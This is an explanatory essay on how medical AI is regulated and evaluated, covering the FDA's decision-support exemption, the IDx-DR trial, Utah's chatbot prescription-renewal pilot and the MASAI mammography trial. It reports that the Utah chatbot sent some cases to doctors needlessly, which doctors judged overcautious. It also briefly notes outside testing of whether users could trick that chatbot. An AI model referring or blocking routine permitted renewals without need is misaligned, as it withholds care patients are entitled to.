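If medical software counts as a device under US law, its maker must generally give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency for drugs and medical devices, evidence that the software performs well enough. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that only advises doctors from device regulation if it meets four criteria, the last of which is that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. For exempt software, the law relies on each doctor to judge each recommendation instead of having the FDA judge evidence of accuracy.

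The melanoma detector from the EU example would have to be regulated as a medical device, even though a GP can override it, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.

### IDx-DR and the proof of accuracy

IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system authorised by the FDA in any field of medicine, so no clinician has to interpret the image or the result. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), either the result is that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or it is that the patient should be tested again in 12 months. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, so the aim was to test them where they already go for care. Requiring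 a specialist to confirm every result would have defeated that aim.

Nobody checks IDx-DR's output, so the case for it rested on a trial, which *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes. In the first half of 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at 10 primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded those by majority vote without seeing the software's results. The company behind IDx-DR paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from accessing it until the data were final.

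| | Preset target | Result | 95% confidence interval | Level the statistical test had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% |

These results cover the 819 people for whom both the software and the experts produced a result. The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and missed 25. It cleared 556 of the other 621 and referred 65. The percentages in the table differ slightly from those these counts give because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for the fact that the researchers deliberately recruited extra people with high blood sugar to get enough cases.

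The measured sensitivity beat the 85% target, but its confidence interval extends well below 85%, so the trial established statistically only that the sensitivity is above 75%. The company decided how to handle this uncertainty with input from the FDA before anyone saw the results, whereas the EU Act leaves that choice to the provider of the melanoma detector. Abràmoff and colleagues also checked whether the software could have passed only because of missing data. Complete expert grading was missing for 40 people, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which still passes the test against 75%.

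The misses were mostly in milder cases. The software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight. But the trial tested it for only one disease. It flagged five of the eleven people who had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. A specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed more, a drawback of removing the specialist that the sensitivity figure doesn't measure.

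The figure also depends on the photographs and the grading standard. An almost identical version of the software had scored 97% on a laboratory dataset, where the experts graded the same images that the software analyzed. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, reports a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. The human benchmark also varies. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly achieved sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the standard used in their trial.

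The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* created a new category for this kind of software. Its rules require a description of the patients and clinical setting in which the maker tested the software, so a clinic can compare those patients with its own. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review of such systems, the manufacturer also accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians. The review calls this arrangement exceptional, but it makes sense because no clinician has to check the product's readings.

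The FDA has since cleared other autonomous eye tests. It cleared EyeArt in 2020, and *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* reports that the test had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%. The agency cleared AEYE-DS in November 2022, according to *AEYE-DS* (2022) from Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA data. The maker had to show a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, and measured about 93% and 91% in a study of 531 people. The trials had different patients, so these figures can't show which product is more accurate.

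Later versions of IDx-DR did not need a new trial. Innolitics (2021) records that one update relied on software checks and a usability study, in which untrained operators took good enough photographs. For another update, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists a new analysis of 850 participants from the original trial. Device regulation requires evidence of performance, but much of that evidence can be years old.

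### How advice software escapes device regulation

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the four criteria. It isn't binding, and makers may meet the criteria in other ways.

None of the first three criteria sets a required level of accuracy. The first excludes software that analyses medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace or a continuous series of glucose readings. The second requires software to work from ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result, a patient's history or a clinical guideline. The third requires it to give recommendations that support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. Software that advises patients therefore remains a device.

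The fourth criterion concerns the doctor's review. The maker must intend the doctor to be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling tell her:

- what the product is for, and which professionals and patients it is meant for
- which information it needs, where that comes from and how good it must be
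- in plain language, how the algorithm works in general, what data its developers used and how it performed in clinical studies
- which facts about the particular patient matter to the recommendation, and which are missing or unexpected

The third item means that accuracy still matters under the exemption, but doctors judge the evidence instead of the FDA. An FDA reviewer can ask for data on a device and refuse permission to sell it. A doctor reading a label can decide only whether to use the software for her patient. She may learn that its developers tested it on few people over 80, and discount its advice for an 85-year-old. But she can't order a better study, and she has to assess the software alongside the rest of her work.

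The FDA also says developers should put the information that matters most for the decision first and avoid overloading the reader. "In some cases," they may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. The guidance doesn't call for measuring how often doctors notice bad recommendations, so software can qualify without evidence that they do.

### Time pressure and automation

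The FDA does not accept that a doctor can independently review advice for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because she is unlikely to have enough time. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device rules. If the same program predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, it is a device. Software that suggests a care pathway for chronic back pain can also avoid device rules, but they apply if it does so for acute back pain after an accident. They also apply to an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

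This reflects the FDA's concern about automation bias. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where the doctor follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where she fails to act because nothing prompted her. The agency considers both more likely in an emergency because she has less time to consider other information. It also says it takes the software's level of automation into account, but gives no scale or cut-off for it.

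*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, points out that the FDA's only citation on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The citation is thin, but it is still reasonable to expect people to check less when they have less time. The more serious weakness is that the test considers how urgent the decision is, not how much time the doctor has. A GP with eight minutes per patient may have no more time to examine advice on cholesterol drugs than a hospital doctor has to examine an alarm. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA simply states that the intended doctor "is expected to have sufficient time and training".

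Much of this was already in the FDA's 2022 guidance, which put time pressure under both the third and fourth criteria. According to BioWorld, the lawyer Brad Thompson objected that Congress had never written a time-critical test into the law. The 2026 version puts the test only under the fourth criterion, which ties it more clearly to the statute's wording, but the test still excludes much the same products. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

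The treatment of single recommendations changed more. In 2022 the FDA said that doctors are more likely to accept a single answer than to choose uncritically from a list, so software that gave one specific answer failed the third criterion. Risk scores also failed. This pushed developers to list alternatives even when only one option was sensible. The agency has kept its reading of the law but now says it will not enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include some risk scores. It doesn't explain who decides that only one option is appropriate, and the output alone wouldn't show whether a program had wrongly left out alternatives.

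The guidance also loosened what makers disclose about the algorithm. They previously had to summarise the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations. They now summarise the "general approach" in a level of detail that suits the user, and this summary may include the logic. Covington adds that the guidance doesn't directly address how AI products such as chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria, or how the FDA will regulate automated prescription renewals, which Utah is piloting.

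### One product that shows its reasons and one that does not

Two of the FDA's hypothetical products differ mainly in what they show the doctor. One ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, and the other ranks approved treatments for depression. Both take the patient's diagnosis and demographic details from the medical record and compare them with results in a database of clinical studies. Neither decision is urgent, and the doctor knows which details the software used in both cases.

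The chemotherapy program meets the fourth criterion. It gives the doctor the full reports of the studies, explains how its makers selected them and summarises the strength of each. It also identifies the studies that best match the patient, gives the basis for the ranking and shows the warnings on the drugs' labels. The depression program, as the FDA (2026) describes it, is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or show the warnings.

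Suppose each program ranks a drug first for a 79-year-old because of a study that enrolled nobody over 65. The oncologist can open the study, see the age limit and choose another drug. The psychiatrist sees only the ranking, so even if she knows the study, she can't tell from the program that the ranking was based on it.

The exemption also assumes a review that the oncologist may not have time to do. If the chemotherapy ranking draws on 12 studies and she needs ten minutes for each, a full review takes two hours per patient. In practice she might read the summary of the closest study and accept the top drug. The product would still qualify, because the criterion concerns what the maker intends and enables, not what doctors do. The FDA also doesn't say in either description which program gives better advice. The depression program could be right more often and still be the one that has to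 go through device regulation.

A summary of good performance doesn't qualify a program for the exemption either. A third hypothetical program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. Doctors receive a summary of its performance, based on later cancer detection. The FDA still classes it as a device, because doctors can't see exactly which inputs it uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced a recommendation. Its maker can either disclose more to doctors or take the evidence to the FDA, so an opaque program can still be sold legally if it meets the rules for devices.

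### Should accuracy come before explanation?

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that accuracy should come first. Medicine rightly accepts treatments that work even when nobody knows the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. A full justification of a medical recommendation would derive it from a model of causes in the body and from principles of treatment. But where knowledge of those causes is incomplete, a justification can be persuasive but wrong, while a good trial can still show whether the recommendation is right. On this view, the chemotherapy program should still have to be tested even though it displays its studies, and the depression program's lack of explanation matters less than its results.

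The comparison with drugs has limits. An aspirin tablet is the same chemical in every hospital, but a program's inputs change with the cameras, the record-keeping and the patients. Knowing what a program relies on helps a doctor see when a trial's results may not apply. Anyone who knew that the wolf classifier described earlier relied on snow would distrust it in winter, despite its perfect score. Drug trials also usually measure what happens to patients, whereas the IDx-DR trial measured agreement with expert graders, not how many people kept their sight.

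In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that a program's benefits depend on what doctors and patients do with its output. Suppose 100 patients need a different treatment. An opaque program identifies 90 of them, but doctors act on only 70% of its recommendations, so 63 patients benefit. A less accurate program that doctors can understand identifies 80, and doctors act on 90% of its recommendations, so 72 benefit. The result would reverse if doctors trusted the opaque program enough to act on more than 80% of its recommendations. London's argument still holds if what matters is the combined accuracy of the doctor and the program, which trials of radiologists using AI try to measure.

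Explanations can also mislead, as Boris Babic and co-authors argued in 2021. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes their distinction between interpretable and explainable models. An interpretable model has workings that people can follow. An explainable model remains opaque and still makes the decision, but its developers add a second, simpler function that approximates its outputs. Babic and his co-authors said the growing consensus for requiring such explanations in health care overstates their benefits and understates their drawbacks.

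If the simple function agrees with the opaque model on 95% of 1,000 patients, then for the other 50 it gives reasons for a different answer. Even when the two agree, they may do so for different reasons. The explanation could cite the shape of a wolf's ears when the classifier had used the snow. A doctor who reads a sensible explanation for a wrong output may become more willing to accept it, and would then catch fewer of the model's errors. The fourth criterion offers little protection against this, because the guidance doesn't specify how closely an explanation must match what the model did. The chemotherapy program avoids much of the problem, since the doctor can check its ranking against the studies.

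*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still help users predict how the model will behave, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Researchers could test the accuracy claim by giving doctors the same outputs with and without explanations, including some wrong outputs, and comparing how often the doctors catch errors and how often they override correct outputs. If explanations make doctors more likely to agree with right and wrong outputs alike, they increase trust without improving review.

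Blackman finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. IDx-DR is autonomous but only partly a black box. It has separate detectors for signs that eye doctors have long recognised, such as small haemorrhages, and another algorithm combines their findings. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design makes the system more robust to small changes in the images and less likely to be biased by race or ethnicity, and their trial found that neither race nor ethnicity significantly affected sensitivity. Developers can sometimes use features that doctors understand without giving up accuracy.

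### What two citizens' juries chose

Patients also have a stake in this dispute. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members of the public, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing and questioning experts. The jurors considered automated decisions in four settings and chose between three systems. System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

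| Votes out of 36 | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors wanted the system that would save lives and waste fewer organs. A stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In other cases, jurors valued explanations because they helped humans find and correct bias, and because people could learn from them and improve their prospects, as when a rejected applicant uses the reasons in the next application.

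The medical majorities are large, but 36 people are a small sample, and the two juries differed on recruitment. Manchester split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose System B. The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, not to match real products. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of survey experiments, agrees with the medical votes, but one of its studies likewise told participants that more accurate AI is often less explainable. People who accept that premise may be giving up explanations they could have had without losing accuracy.

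The jurors were also choosing between automated decisions, as with IDx-DR, where the patient would get an explanation afterward. Under the FDA's exemption, explanations are meant to help a doctor catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. A juror could therefore vote for System C and, without contradiction, still want her oncologist to be able to read the study behind a recommended drug.

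## Prescription renewal in Utah: when measured agreement replaces a doctor's review

In Utah, an AI chatbot renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, for about 190 common drugs. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. If the doctors agree with the system often enough, the state can let it send renewals on its own, so their agreement serves as the evidence, as a trial did for IDx-DR. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 as the first of its kind in the country (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Doctronic, the company behind the chatbot, also sells video visits with human doctors.

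Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend such rules for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Although it is called a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals as long as the company follows the agreed procedure, but patients can still sue.

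### From identity check to pharmacy

Suppose a man takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat, and has run out of refills. He creates an account, uploads an identity document and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). He then photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is his. If it can't, the request ends.

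The system then checks Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise the chatbot asks the man why he takes apixaban, whether it is working, what else he takes, and whether he has new symptoms, allergies, illnesses or test results. If he mentions black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, the system should send him to a doctor. It must also do so if his answers conflict or the case is too complex for its guidelines.

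If nothing worrying comes up, the system recommends a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't change the dose, start a new drug or renew controlled substances. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and has to see a clinician in person or by video after a limited number of renewals.

### Three phases and the count of 250

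The agreement reduces the doctors' part in three steps.

| Phase | What doctors review | Length, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | First 250 patients |
| Two | Every decision, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Rest of the pilot |

Press reports disagreed about how many cases doctors would review in the first phase. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, and Becker's Hospital Review, in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, both reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug. Healthesystems reported 250 patients in total, which matches the signed text. The state has since amended that text. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now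 advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

The change matters because some drugs are much riskier than others. Under the original rule, nearly all of the first 250 patients could have wanted blood pressure pills, and blood thinners would still have moved to phase two with hardly any reviews. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement, doctors must now review at least 2,250 renewals before all the drugs can leave phase one. But apixaban is in the same class as aspirin, so 250 reviews mostly of aspirin renewals could still move apixaban to phase two.

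### The 99.2% figure

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The system's treatment plan matched the human clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Utah officials said the study helped inform their decision (Medical Economics, 2026). Company scientists wrote the study, and nobody independent reviewed it, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

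Treatment plans matched in 496 cases and diagnoses in 405, so in at least 91 cases the system and the clinician agreed on the treatment but not on the diagnosis. This can be harmless, because rest and fluids suit several minor infections. It also means that matching the clinician's plan is a fairly easy test to pass.

The larger problem is that the study didn't test renewals. An urgent-care patient arrives with a new complaint, and the clinician works out what it is. A patient who wants more apixaban already has a diagnosis and a treatment, so the reviewer needs to check whether anything has changed since a doctor prescribed it. His kidneys may be failing, or another doctor may have told him to stop taking it. A system could be very good at diagnosing sore throats and still be bad at noticing these changes.

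### What the first five months showed

The state published the pilot's first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system sent the other 28% to a doctor, who thought the referral was right in 69% of those cases and overcautious in the rest. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

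| What the system did | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Sent the case to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 |

In the 65 disputed renewals, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed them and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate from 91% to 97%, the figure in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

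This second look could only improve the result, because it covered only the renewals that the first doctor had questioned. Suppose the second doctors were just as demanding and would also have questioned 9% of all the renewals. They shared the first doctor's doubts about 3% of the renewals, so they would have questioned another 6% that she had approved. At least one of the two doctors would then approve 97% of the renewals, but both would approve only 85%.

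The choice between these figures could decide whether a system passes. For newer pilots in which AI starts a treatment, the state requires at least 95% agreement before doctors stop reviewing prescriptions in advance. Doctronic would pass that test at 97% and fail it at 91%. Its own signed agreement lists how often the AI agrees with doctors as a benchmark but sets no figure. A fixed figure and counting method might hurt the company, but they would at least make clear what counts as failure.

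### Why agreement is a weak test of correctness

It makes sense to compare the system with doctors, because nobody has an answer key for renewals and doctors would otherwise decide them. Doctors also disagree with each other, so 100% agreement would be an unreasonable target. According to *Healthcare AI*, slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. If that holds up, the system's recommendations look much like an ordinary doctor's.

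Software that matches a doctor is only as good as that doctor, though. Some ophthalmologists in the studies mentioned earlier found only about a third of diabetic retinopathy cases. Software that copied them perfectly would have agreed with them 100% of the time and missed the other two thirds.

In Utah the doctor also judges each renewal on the information the system gathered. If the man on apixaban has black stools but thinks nothing of it, and the chatbot doesn't ask clearly enough, the doctor reads an unremarkable history and approves the renewal. The system and the doctor are both wrong, but the case counts as agreement. The graders in the IDx-DR trial could catch mistakes of this kind because they worked from their own photographs. Utah's reviewers work for Doctronic. They also start from the system's recommendation, which could lead to automation bias.

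A high agreement rate is also easier to reach when most requests are suitable for renewal. If the doctors would have renewed the 87 cases in which they called the system overcautious, they considered 742 of the 1,000 requests suitable. A program that renewed everything would then have matched them 742 times. Doctronic's system matched them 848 times, a much smaller improvement than "91%" suggests.

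An agreement rate also doesn't show how much harm the disagreements could do. A needless referral takes up some of a patient's time, while wrongly renewing a blood thinner could kill him. Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that the ratings fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". That is somewhat reassuring, but the analysis covered only disagreements, so it excluded any cases in which the doctor and the system made the same mistake.

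### What a small sample can rule out

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample behind these results as small. With 250 reviewed recommendations, an agreement rate of 91% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to 94%. That interval is narrow enough to show that the doctors usually agree with the recommendations, but not to show that serious harm is rare.

The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents when it wrote the status page. Even if 250 renewals cause no serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Doctronic's founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a rate of 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would seriously harm 120 people. The real rate is probably far lower, but showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without serious harm. Somebody would also have to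 follow up with the patients instead of waiting for complaints.

Phase one also can't show how safe the system is on its own, because doctors are there to stop its mistakes. In phase two, the 65 disputed renewals in the table would already be at the pharmacy when a doctor asked for a blood test. She could still phone the patient, perhaps before he had taken many pills. In phase three, at least 90% of wrong renewals would fall outside the monthly sample, and a patient with a 30-day supply might finish it before a doctor looked at his case.

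### The case for faster renewals

Supporters of the pilot compare it with patients' current access to care. The May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic's founders say a renewal almost always takes less than half an hour. It costs $4, compared with $39 for one of the company's video visits.

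People who run out of medicine can come to serious harm. The memo cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the medicine, including being unable to afford it. Renewing prescriptions by chatbot could help with only some of that 30%.

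The memo's stronger point is that doctors often approve refills from a queue, with little review of each patient. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's records alone. A chatbot that asks every patient about side effects may well check patients more carefully than a tired doctor clearing 40 requests at the end of the day. According to the status page, the office had only anecdotes about benefits and had left most measurement of them to later phases. A trial could compare patients who use the chatbot with similar patients who renew in the usual way, and count missed doses and hospital visits.

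### Doctors' objections and the missing record

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may spend months or years on outdated treatment. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

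The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main reason was that a doctor still reviewed every refill. That reasonably answers the concern about patients in phase one, but the board's objection is much stronger for the phases in which a doctor reviews refills later or not at all.

Other groups raised the same concern. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy organisation, argued that renewing prescriptions isn't a low-risk administrative task, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in a medical journal, adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems. Even when a renewal is correct, the patient can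 miss a visit at which someone would have measured his blood pressure.

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Phase one is a reasonable way to collect such data, since a doctor reviews the system's decisions before they affect the patient. But the state had agreed to the later phases before it had any data.

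Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed. A full health record would also show blood tests, blood pressure, a new pregnancy, or a specialist's note that the patient should stop the drug. The office's own memo concedes that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers, but recommends against requiring access to the full record because that would shut out people without a regular doctor. Doctronic would instead encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and would record the reasons of those who declined both.

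The drug list appears to include medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, although the memo says it already excludes them. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo says kidney tests are relevant, and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug for which it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

The state has removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine. For apixaban and two other drugs that prevent clots, the memo proposes set questions about bleeding, a first supply of only 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file. Those checks would help the man in the example in a way that a second doctor reading the same chat could not.

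### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memo called for the state to remove the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The FAQ now states that companies in these pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

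A licensed doctor's name also appears on every renewal. The FAQ presents this as proof that a practitioner is accountable for each order, and adds that licensing standards for clinicians are "untouched". But under the signed agreement, the licensing division will not enforce several professional conduct rules against a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber, if she has no direct contact with the patient. Although this is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, it means her name may add little supervision in the later phases.

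### Independent review and the next phase

The Stanford summary criticised the pilot in March for having no plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started such an evaluation. An outside team also tested whether people could trick the system and found potential vulnerabilities, although the office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the danger to typical users. The evaluation will be most useful if it re-examines approved renewals as well as disputed ones, with access to full health records.

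It will also need to keep up with changes to the system. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, now that doctors have called many referrals overcautious. Some of the 87 overcautious referrals in the table would then become renewals, but some of the 193 that doctors thought were right might too. The 91% figure describes the system before any such change.

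Phase one was still under way about seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the FAQ still makes phase two conditional on the office's approval. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, with no automatic renewal. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the state announced three more medical pilots on 5 October, including one in which a company called August AI will renew prescriptions. Outside evaluators must also review new proposals before approval, which was not required for Doctronic's.

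## Radiology: testing the reader and the software together

Utah's reviewers could record how often they agreed with the prescription software, but not how often both were wrong. Shared mistakes are easier to detect in breast screening, because doctors usually discover a missed cancer eventually. Researchers can have radiologists and software screen patients together, wait, and then compare the cancers found and missed with the results of radiologists working alone. This tests the combined performance of radiologists and software, so researchers don't have to decide which was right in each disagreement.

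### How MASAI shared out the scans

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could take over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

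In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale that puts roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software therefore replaced the second reader for about nine women in ten.

It also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more. The screen hid these marks at first, and Hernström and colleagues told the radiologists to turn them on only after reading the scan themselves. This resembles the stronger design for the melanoma detector, in which the GP forms her own opinion before seeing the program's. But the MASAI radiologists could see the risk score from the start, so their first reading wasn't fully independent. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were also told to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm,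 so they needed a reason to disagree with the software.

The software failed to analyse 342 scans in the AI group, and those scans got ordinary double reading. The researchers still counted the women in the AI group. The results therefore describe what a clinic gets when it adopts the arrangement, including when the software doesn't work.

### More cancers from fewer readings

| | AI support | Double reading without AI |
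|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The groups were almost the same size, so the counts can be compared directly. Radiologists with AI support called back 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, and they did 44% fewer readings. Their detection rate was 29% higher (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

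The trial doesn't show how many of the 76 extra cancers radiologists found because of the marks, and how many because a high score made them look harder. A health service can choose between the two arrangements without knowing this, but it would need to know before changing one part, for example by dropping the second reader for scans that score 10, because MASAI didn't test that version.

Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, either. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and a woman who learns of one may have unnecessary surgery. Of the extra cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were "in situ", meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. In situ cancers raise more concern about unnecessary treatment, but about half of the extra ones were high-grade, and the number of lowest-grade ones did not increase.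 The extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. This suggests that the software wasn't mainly finding harmless cancers, though it doesn't prove that the women will live longer.

### Cancers that appeared between screenings

A harder test is to count interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These include cancers that the radiologists missed, and finding more harmless cancers does not lower the count. MASAI's designers made it the main outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

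That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. A summary by Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), says that AI-assisted screening "achieved a 12% reduction", which is too strong because the trial didn't show that screening got better. The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher, which it narrowly did, so it showed that nearly halving the reading work did not make screening much worse on this measure.

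The 20% limit is a value judgment, like the pass mark for the melanoma detector. At the rate in the double-reading group, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. A health service that is months behind with its screening might accept a risk that one with plenty of radiologists might refuse. A stricter limit would also have required a larger trial, because interval cancers are so rare that the researchers needed 100,000 women even to test the 20% limit.

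Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, although interval cancers didn't fall significantly. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 cases with AI support and 93 without, so the AI group had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the remaining 65 extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that radiologists would otherwise have found at a later screening, some may be harmless, and some may reflect chance differences between the groups.

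All 65 count as cancers that screening caught, so they raise the measured sensitivity. Without them, the AI group's sensitivity would be about 77%. The next round of screening could help explain them. If AI support found cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time.

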